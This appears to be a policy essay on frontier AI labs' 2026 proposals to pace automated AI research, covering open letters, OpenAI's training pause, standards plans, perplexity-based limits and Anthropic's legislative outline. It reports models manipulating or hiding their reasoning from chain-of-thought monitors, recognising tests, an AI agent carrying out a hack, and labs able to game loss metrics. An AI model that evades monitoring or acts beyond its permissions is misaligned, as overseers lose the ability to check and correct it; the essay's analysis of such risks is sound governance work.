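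The number of signatures is good evidence that people inside the labs wanted to prepare for a slowdown, but weaker evidence that they wanted one. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervened. Both comments appear in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. By contrast, Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

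Dean Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI, thought a coordination mechanism could start with only the United States and China. The forum OpenAI had been promoting would instead start with nearly everyone except China. Ball's version makes more sense for a slowdown, though the forum might be better for testing standards. OpenAI could reasonably support both, but it had not explained how they would fit together.

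The letter soon drew criticism. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The letter says the effort has to be international, though it does not name China. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to most of them, who do not run a company, but it has some force against Amodei, who does. A company that will not stop alone could still do more than sign, for instance by letting outsiders test verification methods on its data centres.

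Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the letter was too soft. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" let readers think of hacking incidents when many signatories had human extinction in mind, and he would have asked for the option to stop. Although thezvi agreed with much of this, he defended the wording because he thought a stronger letter would have lost signatures. He especially liked the word "pace", which people could accept without deciding whether AI should slow down yet. The same vagueness will make the letter harder to act on, because any tool for pacing the frontier has to measure and limit something, and the signatories had not agreed on what.

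OpenAI had also signed a rival letter that month, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July, which Microsoft organised to discourage the government from restricting models that anyone can download. Supporting open models can make it harder to prepare for a slowdown, though the two are compatible. Once a lab has published a frontier model, no authority can recall it, and other developers can build on it during a slowdown. Any agreement would probably have to cover the release of such models as well as the training of new ones.

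President Trump gave the signatories only limited encouragement. When asked about AI in the week of the letter, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and the other company, he said, "We're looking at controls." But according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026), he did not want to restrict developers from building new models. Any real slowdown would require such restrictions.

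## OpenAI's September 2026 plan for global standards

Three weeks after the open letter, OpenAI announced that it had halted some of its own training for safety reasons. In September it asked governments to agree on global standards for frontier AI, including AI that helps build its own successors. The plan covered what labs should measure and report in more detail than the June essay had, but it gave nobody the power to slow a lab down.

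### The halted training

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, have testers attack them and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company wanted to train at a smaller scale first, to see how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

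The halt followed the July security incident involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

On 18 August, SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) covered OpenAI's announcement of the pause, so it had begun by then, although some reports date it to late August and others to September. The exact start is less clear. OpenAI noticed the first signs about Astra on 7 August, and a two-week pause that began after that would not have ended by the 18th, so either the pause began before the Astra finding or OpenAI announced it while it was still going on. The September date may come from Lehane (2026), who mentioned in *The AI policy window is open.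 We need to act* on 9 September that the company had slowed or stopped work before.

OpenAI described the two-week pause as temporary, which implies that ordinary reinforcement learning resumed, but it gave no date for the largest run. It did not answer The Guardian's questions about when the slowdown began or when training would return to normal pace, according to NEXTA's *OpenAI slows down training after its AI carried out hack*.

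The halt was also fairly narrow. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described it as a pause in "some aspects" of training, and the rest of OpenAI's research continued. Fortune reported that experiments per researcher in mid-August were at their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI had also reassigned most of the chips it took from Astra-class training to other models.

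The episode is good evidence that a frontier lab will delay a commercially important run when its own systems alarm it. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and would decide when it had enough evidence to continue. A competitor considering whether to slow down too would have had to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's word.

### "An Alien Mind"

On 6 September Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for "extreme caution". Internal results had led him to strongly expect that AI could keep improving at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He thought the systems of the next few years would probably bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones and do more and more of their own development. He was concerned that nobody was prepared.

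Part of his case is that training repeats a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of compute, and nobody can fully explain how the resulting system behaves. OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the company. Current methods also improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and it is becoming harder to know exactly how capable a model is. If an agreement used tests to decide when to slow down, those tests might miss the abilities that matter most.

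Pachocki separated two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. He considered value alignment more important in the long term. It is difficult because a model has to apply what it learned in training to situations unlike any it has met. Labs can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but this may fail in situations the training did not cover. They can also rely on good examples in the data a model first learns from, but training it hard enough on difficult objectives afterwards can teach it to distort its well-meaning reasoning to suit the goal.

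OpenAI lacks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, so it has relied mainly on reading their chains of thought, which it tries to leave unsupervised during training. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning out. OpenAI was losing confidence in one of its main safeguards within a year of October 2025, when Pachocki had presented a safety plan that included chain-of-thought faithfulness. He thought the problems might be solvable, but expected AI progress to depend increasingly on how far researchers could trust their monitoring.

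OpenAI nonetheless continued to pursue recursive self-improvement. Pachocki's main reason was that he saw no other way to remain at the frontier of AI research. OpenAI had made the same argument around 2017, when it decided to seek far more compute than planned because it believed only labs at the frontier could influence the effects of AGI. Pachocki also argued that safety methods have usually come from general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only once models reasoned in words. He thought people would need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI, and called this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly.

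The argument about staying at the frontier is the weakest of these for anyone outside OpenAI, because every other lab can make it too, and if they all do, each one speeds up because the others might. Pachocki partly acknowledged this, stressing that he was not recommending a great acceleration of AI research as the right collective action. He described self-improvement as where the current path leads, but OpenAI had also chosen that path over others. He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that more, but did not make this a priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research seemed more urgent.

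The argument about safety methods is stronger, but it supports directing automated research towards alignment more than it supports speed. Pachocki wanted both that research and a coordinated slowdown when researchers needed time to build confidence in their safeguards. He proposed turning the labs' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars", meaning standards a lab must meet before continuing development. Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

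His conclusion went well beyond the June essay. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars existed. He also wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, a commitment he and Altman had not made in June. Although he gave no date or measurable condition, the chief scientist of a leading lab had now said publicly that there was a limit to how long the race could responsibly continue. Six days later, Amodei made his own call to slow down.

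### The commitments of 9 September

Lehane turned some of this into policy three days later. He promised that OpenAI would work with Congress on mandatory national safety rules, continue to support state laws until Congress acted, develop standards with other labs, and advocate compatible standards internationally. The international standards were to cover how to measure capabilities, manage risk and preserve human control, as well as when and how development should slow or stop.

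This was OpenAI's clearest official statement of what should trigger a slowdown. Lehane wrote that if a lab could not meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth, it should put the safety bars first. He asked governments to set those bars together but did not propose a specific one. The June essay had only said "when needed". A shared safety bar is a better trigger because outsiders can, at least in principle, check whether a lab has met it.

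Lehane wanted Congress to act on national rules before it adjourned and to apply them only to the handful of well-funded labs at the frontier. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour. They would also have to promptly notify any outside organisation if a model under development got past that organisation's security without permission and gained material access to protected systems or confidential data, even if the model altered or destroyed nothing.

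He also endorsed four California bills: two on independent assessors and auditors of AI, one on chatbots used by children, and one on the screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously withheld support from some of the bills, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) correctly described OpenAI's move toward binding rules but made it sound too sudden. The company had reversed its position since Altman's 2025 testimony, in which he asked for regulation that would not slow it down. But OpenAI had already asked for compulsory testing and audits in its June blueprint, which Lehane still presented as the way to a federal law. He did not ask Congress to let the evaluator block a release.

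### The plan of 21 September

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* twelve days later, at the start of a week in which Altman was due to address the UN Security Council and the White House was due to host Xi Jinping. The paper called on the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier AI, particularly for recursive self-improvement.

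The first part of the plan is a mechanism for making national and international standards compatible. It would build on the AI safety institutes, which are government offices with technical staff that mostly test models and advise. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, according to IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, and governments agreed at a summit in Seoul the following May to link such institutes in a network. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reported that OpenAI named institutes in ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

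The American member, CAISI, would have the central role. Standard-setting would run through CAISI and national industry bodies, which would consult independent experts, academics and developers of open and closed models. The standards would apply to frontier models, which the institutes would identify by their scores on capability benchmarks. Each government would then decide whether to write the standards into law. OpenAI wrote that the standards would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that they should not favour particular companies, countries or business models.

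A common standard could therefore become compulsory in one country and remain advice in another. OpenAI compared this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up authority over their own industries. A government might join because it would influence the standards and could still reject any it disliked, including those that would slow its own labs.

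The second part of the plan covers the content of the standards, including a set that would measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, such as how much research AI does by itself inside a company. Until then each lab had used its own measures, which can produce very different results. Agents already supplied about three-quarters of the effort in OpenAI's research organisation, counted in working days, but they did very little of the high-level planning. Anthropic looked at the overall pace of its progress. If an agreement started a slowdown when AI did half of a lab's research, OpenAI would already have passed that threshold measured by working days, but would be far below it measured by planning. Agreeing on the measure would therefore settle much of the argument about when a slowdown should start.

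Another set of standards would cover human oversight, especially which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. People already intervened often in OpenAI's own research, but the company decided when. A common rule could require the same checks at every lab. However, a review would not necessarily stop the research, and the reviewer would still work for the lab.

The last set of standards would have labs classify incidents on a common severity scale and follow shared rules for tracking and reporting them. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, that the standards should cover incidents in testing as well as those after release. OpenAI was already developing its own framework for reporting misalignment, which Lehane had hoped would inform federal policy. That framework could become the draft for everyone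 else, and Khan's warning about letting labs define their own benchmarks would apply to it too.

These common rules might have been useful immediately. The weekend before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Both governments would need to agree on which incidents are that serious, and a common scale would give them a starting point. Such a scale would also be much easier to negotiate than a limit on training.

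OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". It was concerned that people might lose the ability to oversee research they no longer understood. It cited the July incident as a preview of such risks, though it said self-improvement had not directly caused the incident.

But OpenAI also repeated that its first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment and find ways for people to stay involved in self-improvement. The distinction between AI that speeds up research and AI that runs it is reasonable, but in practice a lab could move gradually from the first to the second as people approve more work with less time to check it. The safety condition also does not specify who would decide that self-improvement had become safe.

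OpenAI's case for American leadership was partly practical, since CAISI already existed and the leading Western labs are American. Lehane had also said that the United States needed credible standards at home before it could lead abroad, and that other countries would not adopt American AI they did not trust. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* had argued that a clear, predictable review could speed up responsible releases and keep safety evaluations from delaying them unpredictably. That is a sensible commercial reason to want common standards, but it has little to do with slowing development.

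American leadership makes Chinese participation harder. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), a digest of a Gizmodo article, asked whether Beijing would be happy to trust Washington to define the standards. None of the ten institutes OpenAI named is Chinese. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* treated China's membership as an open question before the network's first meeting in November 2024. OpenAI's rule against favouring particular countries might reassure Beijing a little, but China would still be joining a process that an American agency coordinates.

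### Compared with the body described in June

The plan was in most respects more developed than the June essay, but it asked governments for less.

| | June essay | Plan of 21 September |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | An international organisation, "ultimately" | Existing safety institutes, with standards set through CAISI and national industry bodies |
| Members | None named | The United States in the lead, with institutes in ten other countries |
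| Main work | Coordinating the leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk | Technical standards for measurement, human oversight and incidents |
| Power over labs | None stated | No licences, compulsory reviews or approvals |
| Legal force | Not mentioned | Each government decides |
| Slowing development | An example of the action the body should make possible | Not among the three areas for standards |

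Altman and Pachocki had left the organisation's powers open in June, but OpenAI's September plan explicitly ruled out the strongest ones. The plan differs even more from the inspectorate that OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023. It most resembles the standard-setting forum that Altman described in the Financial Times in July, though that forum would also offer its members access to AI.

The plan's omission of a slowdown is harder to explain than its lack of legal force. Lehane had promised less than two weeks earlier to seek international standards for when development should slow or stop, and Pachocki had wanted enforceable safety bars. The three areas in the plan would help a government recognise when to slow down, but would not commit it to act. OpenAI may have thought a modest plan had a better chance in the week of Xi's visit. White House officials had indicated that they would reject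 worldwide governance of AI, and technical standards are easier to accept than an organisation that could restrain American companies.

### The Security Council and a group without the great powers

Altman and Amodei spoke at a UN Security Council briefing on 23 September. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* listed Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, as the third speaker. A week earlier, Secretary-General Guterres had called for coordinated international action on AI risks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026).

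Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, reported that Altman and Amodei told the foreign ministers at the emergency session that the risks to humanity now required governments to intervene globally and that companies could not simply regulate themselves. Their warning was stronger than OpenAI's plan from two days earlier, which let governments ignore every standard. The two are compatible if OpenAI expected national laws to make the standards binding. But a minister who heard the warning and then read the plan might reasonably have wondered why it left the standards optional.

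The most important response came from US President Trump, who opposed global standards. Swartz described the two executives as directly at odds with his position. Trump did accept some voluntary commitments, signing the White House Accord with leading companies on 29 September. But his opposition to global standards mattered a great deal for OpenAI's plan, because the plan depended on American leadership and CAISI is part of his Commerce Department. The United States could also veto any attempt by the Security Council to impose a slowdown.

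About 20 other countries made a separate move on controlling AI without the United States or China. Such a group can agree on common rules faster because it doesn't have to wait for two rivals to trust each other. It can also decide what companies must do to sell AI in its members' markets. But the UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Even if every other country joined, the group's laws would reach only about a tenth of that power, so it could influence how labs release frontier models much more than how fast they train them.

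### Whether standards without an enforcer can slow anyone

The main objection to OpenAI's plan is that an unenforced standard cannot make a lab slow down. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared how Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI propose to govern AI and found a variety of proposals "without clear rules". Khan had objected to OpenAI's June blueprint on similar grounds. The September plan would give CAISI an international role but no additional power over labs.

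The objection is largely right. If one lab slows down to meet a standard and its competitor ignores it, the competitor gets ahead and loses nothing under the plan. Common measures would make this easier to notice, and the earlier example of two labs showed that a high enough chance of discovery can deter a lab. But deterrence worked in that example because the other lab would respond by racing, and because inspectors could find a lab that was hiding its work. Under the plan, the figures would come mainly from the labs, so a lab could conceal how much research its agents did by reporting less of it.

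OpenAI's comparison with aviation also omits national enforcement. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common standards for flying, does not ground unsafe aircraft, but national regulators do. For AI, OpenAI proposed international standards without enforcement and, in June, a national evaluator that could not stop a release. A country could still give its own regulator that power. If the United States did not, the standards would be weakest there, even though it has the most frontier AI.

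The self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring might do slightly better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that they were modeling it on FINRA, the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. FINRA can fine its members and bar them from the business, largely because the law requires most brokers to belong. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI, a lab that disliked the new body's decisions could leave.

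There is nonetheless a good case for starting with the safety institutes. They already exist, and their governments have agreed to work together, whereas a new international organisation would need a treaty or something close to one. Governments that will not discuss a limit on AI may be willing to discuss how to measure it, and they would need a way to measure AI before they could limit it. If the organisation OpenAI proposed in June had been created immediately, it would have had no agreed way to tell whether automated research was getting out of control.

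This case would be more convincing if CAISI, the institute at the centre of the plan, were stronger. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the administration hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI in 2026, but senior officials fired that person within days. The rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, and could not communicate with other agencies. In the newsletter's assessment, the administration was unlikely to be able to produce a high-quality safety standard any time soon. Other institutes could do some of the technical work, but they have no authority over American labs.

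OpenAI could have made the plan more useful for a slowdown, without changing its modest structure, by tying a pause in training to its scale of incidents. In August the company had stopped some training after a serious incident and a worrying capability finding. Under a shared standard, every frontier lab would do the same at an agreed level of severity, and restart only after an outside evaluator had checked its safeguards. National governments could make the standard binding one at a time, starting with the United States. The standard would restrain labs only after something had gone wrong, and a lab might hide an incident to avoid the pause, so it would need the whistleblower protections and inspections that the plan left out.

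## Capability limits and government action by December 2026

OpenAI's September plan gave governments ways to measure AI progress but set no limit on it. On 22 November the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), asked frontier labs in *Perplexity and Intelligence* to agree on a capability limit that none would pass until they could better understand and monitor their models. On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned the idea into two principles, and Amodei published an outline for an American law that would let the government block training. By then the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from large AI companies, and members of Congress had proposed several bills. But no international body had the power to slow AI development, and governments showed no public sign of negotiating one.

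### What perplexity measures

Pachocki wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. To test it, researchers look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If a text has N tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

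perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a text has four words, each a single token, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. They average 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.83. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would score 1, so lower is better.

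Researchers call the average before the last step (here 1.04) the log-perplexity, or loss. OpenAI published its scores in that form, as the AI researcher Raschka (2026) explained in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

Prediction is closely related to compression. An efficient code uses one bit for a word with probability 1/2 and two bits for a word with probability 1/4, so four words, two of each kind, take six bits. A better predictor gives higher probabilities to the words that occur, so it needs fewer bits. Pachocki thinks most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

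OpenAI had privately tracked its models' log-perplexity since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to show transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities of this kind between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

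These small differences accumulate with every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the real text more than three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does. The fall from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's range would be almost as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though the gain in ability might not be similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity can therefore show that a model is moving beyond the range of earlier models, but it is little help in predicting what the model will be able to do.

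### The case for a common measure

Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a reliable guide to raw capability, whereas models often outgrow a new benchmark within months. Perplexity reflects both better algorithms and more computing power, so an agreement to limit it would not weaken over time as a fixed limit on compute does. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity much better than compute alone, though he was unsure it was exactly the right measure.

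A perplexity limit also avoids the argument about how to count AI's share of research because, as Pachocki noted, perplexity applies however much of a lab's development AI has automated. A lab can track perplexity during training, so it could stop a run at an agreed value.

Pachocki also accepted a small competitive disadvantage to promote the idea, because publishing the scores gave rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

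### How the score can mislead

Comparing labs' perplexity scores is difficult because the labs divide text into tokens differently. In the example, the model gave the whole four-word text a probability of 1/64. If another lab's model gave the text the same probability but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 2.83, although it had predicted the text no better. Davidmanheim (2026) argued in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the scores were easy to adjust. They are right that the scores are easy to adjust, because the labs could measure the loss per character.

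The choice of test text is a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure on their own internal code, which OpenAI keeps out of training. A model trained on more code will probably do better on such a test without improving as much at anything else. The text must also stay out of the training data, or the model can partly recall it instead of predicting it. This is hard to ensure with a public text, but outsiders cannot easily check a private one. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that this had distorted the shape of the published curve. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible. An outside evaluator could solve much of this by testing every lab's models on the same secret text.

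The score's most serious weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make a model much more capable. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and explained what a limit based on loss would miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

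Mowshowitz found little difference in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later training. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have affected the larger GPT-4.5 but had little other effect before late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, which is a good reason to monitor it, but the labs could change their emphasis again.

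Kaplan warned that labs facing a limit on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which he thought "may be a more dangerous path" because it can carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), his evidence was that Anthropic had found signs that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments had contributed to some recent incidents.

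Kaplan also thought a lab could cheat very easily by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed equally capable. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection in a reply to Davidmanheim. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to game. Evaluators who could read a lab's training code would have a reasonable chance of noticing, though outsiders who saw only the final score would not.

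Kaplan proposed that labs also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These additions are sensible, and the last two relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to measure. Pachocki had already written that limits should use perplexity "and other measurements", so the two men disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

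### Altman and Brockman's two principles

Altman and Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Downes (2026) quoted both of its principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second is that labs should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

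Altman and Brockman supported the first principle with an argument OpenAI had not made in June. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quoted their argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. In the June essay, a slowdown was meant to give safety, alignment and resilience time to catch up. A limit based on the new argument could still be necessary after researchers had solved alignment.

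They also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity can be used to compare models with one another, but it does not show when a model has become as capable as a person, so it cannot by itself define a limit on intelligence relative to people.

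Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman's proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a lab broke the rules. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Pachocki had suggested a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring as a possible milestone. But somebody would have to judge whether the replacement worked, and that would be harder if stronger models became better at recognising tests, as Pachocki expected.

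As the proposal stood, each lab would score its own models. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of OpenAI's two November texts, so the organisation that Altman and Pachocki had wanted in June had no stated part in the new limits. Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind, but unverified limits would do little to prevent that. They pointed out that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The date suggests that this halt was separate from the one the company had announced in August.

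A limit that may rise next year can still stop a training run this year, so Downes was too harsh in thinking the post was a fancy way of saying that there were no limits. But the warning is fair if the labs that want to pass the limit also decide when to raise it.

### Whether proof of safety is the right condition

The second principle has a deeper difficulty. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argued against making labs prove that a model is safe before they deploy it. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expected that labs would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

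He also thought such rules would take effect too late, and compared them to waiting until a car is near a cliff before braking. OpenAI's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a limit on development could stop a lab before it built the dangerous model. But researchers could still improve their methods while the limit was in place. Stein-Perlman pointed out that this progress would accumulate, so capability could jump once the limit rose, or if China stole the methods.

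He preferred a limit on the computing power that labs use for AI research, which would slow both the search for better methods and the training of larger models. The limit could take effect without agreement on how dangerous a model was, but inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from a lab's other computing. A research limit is probably the better way to gain time, but a safety requirement is still needed to decide when to use a new model, so a good agreement might well include both.

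### Amodei's two essays

Amodei relied more on law than OpenAI did. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He cited, among other reasons, how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators about the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with the industry to control the pace, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

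*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the second step into an outline for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that presented an unacceptable risk, according to the passage on enforcement quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

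Amodei wanted officials to follow a defined process so that they could not make arbitrary or secret decisions. His company had reason to ask for this because the government had not published its grounds for the June order against Fable 5. Lifland doubted that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment was so weak, but he still preferred government decisions to leaving everything to the companies.

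The most specific limit was a waiting period. A lab that finished a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule resembles Jeremy Howard's June suggestion that the leading lab should keep its best model out of frontier research, but it would be temporary and apply to all labs. It would give evaluators time to study a model before it influenced its successor.

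Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait. In their median estimate, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The model assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which they called generous. These forecasts are very uncertain, and the delay would be shorter if a lab could treat many small improvements as not "significantly greater".

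Anthropic would also try a 14-day wait after training each model that advanced the frontier, and it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the delay moved the start from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs were rarely more than a few months apart.

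The delay probably hurt Anthropic more than it slowed AI. In Lifland's model, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it throughout the period of rapid automation, would postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. This shorter restriction would have more effect because it would keep every new frontier model out of research for a time.

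### Where the two companies agree and differ

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions had moved much closer since June. Both accepted that labs should not pass certain levels of capability until their safeguards improved, and both rejected AI self-improvement without human oversight. Neither wanted a general halt. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, while Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

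Amodei's statement seems to conflict with Anthropic's June paper, in which the company said it would be good to have the option of a temporary pause. The two are compatible if he meant only that nobody should pause now. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Still, the company put less emphasis on a coordinated pause in November than in June.

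| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Common capability limits that labs agree on | A legal waiting period, with government power to block dangerous models |
| Measure | Perplexity and other measurements | Pretraining loss, capability after training, evasion of monitoring, and effect on AI research |
| Who checks | Not stated in November | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside labs |
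| If a lab breaks the rules | Not stated | The government could block release, training or internal use |
| State laws | In June, wanted Congress to override them on frontier risks | States could go further in most areas |
| Steps already taken | A pause in training and testing | A six-week delay and a 14-day wait |

The biggest difference is over enforcement. Amodei's evaluators could check the capability scores that OpenAI wanted labs to share, and a law could make the limits compulsory. Pachocki had raised the possibility of enforceable standards in September, so OpenAI might accept such a law, but Altman and Brockman did not ask for one.

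Lifland's main criticism of Amodei applies to both companies. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The United States would therefore probably need an international agreement, and he wanted the country to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it was serious. Amodei mentioned coordination with China but placed more weight on American law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised Amodei's answer that the United States had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. National rules might be enough if alignment takes another year, but almost certainly not if it takes ten.

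### The charge of regulatory capture

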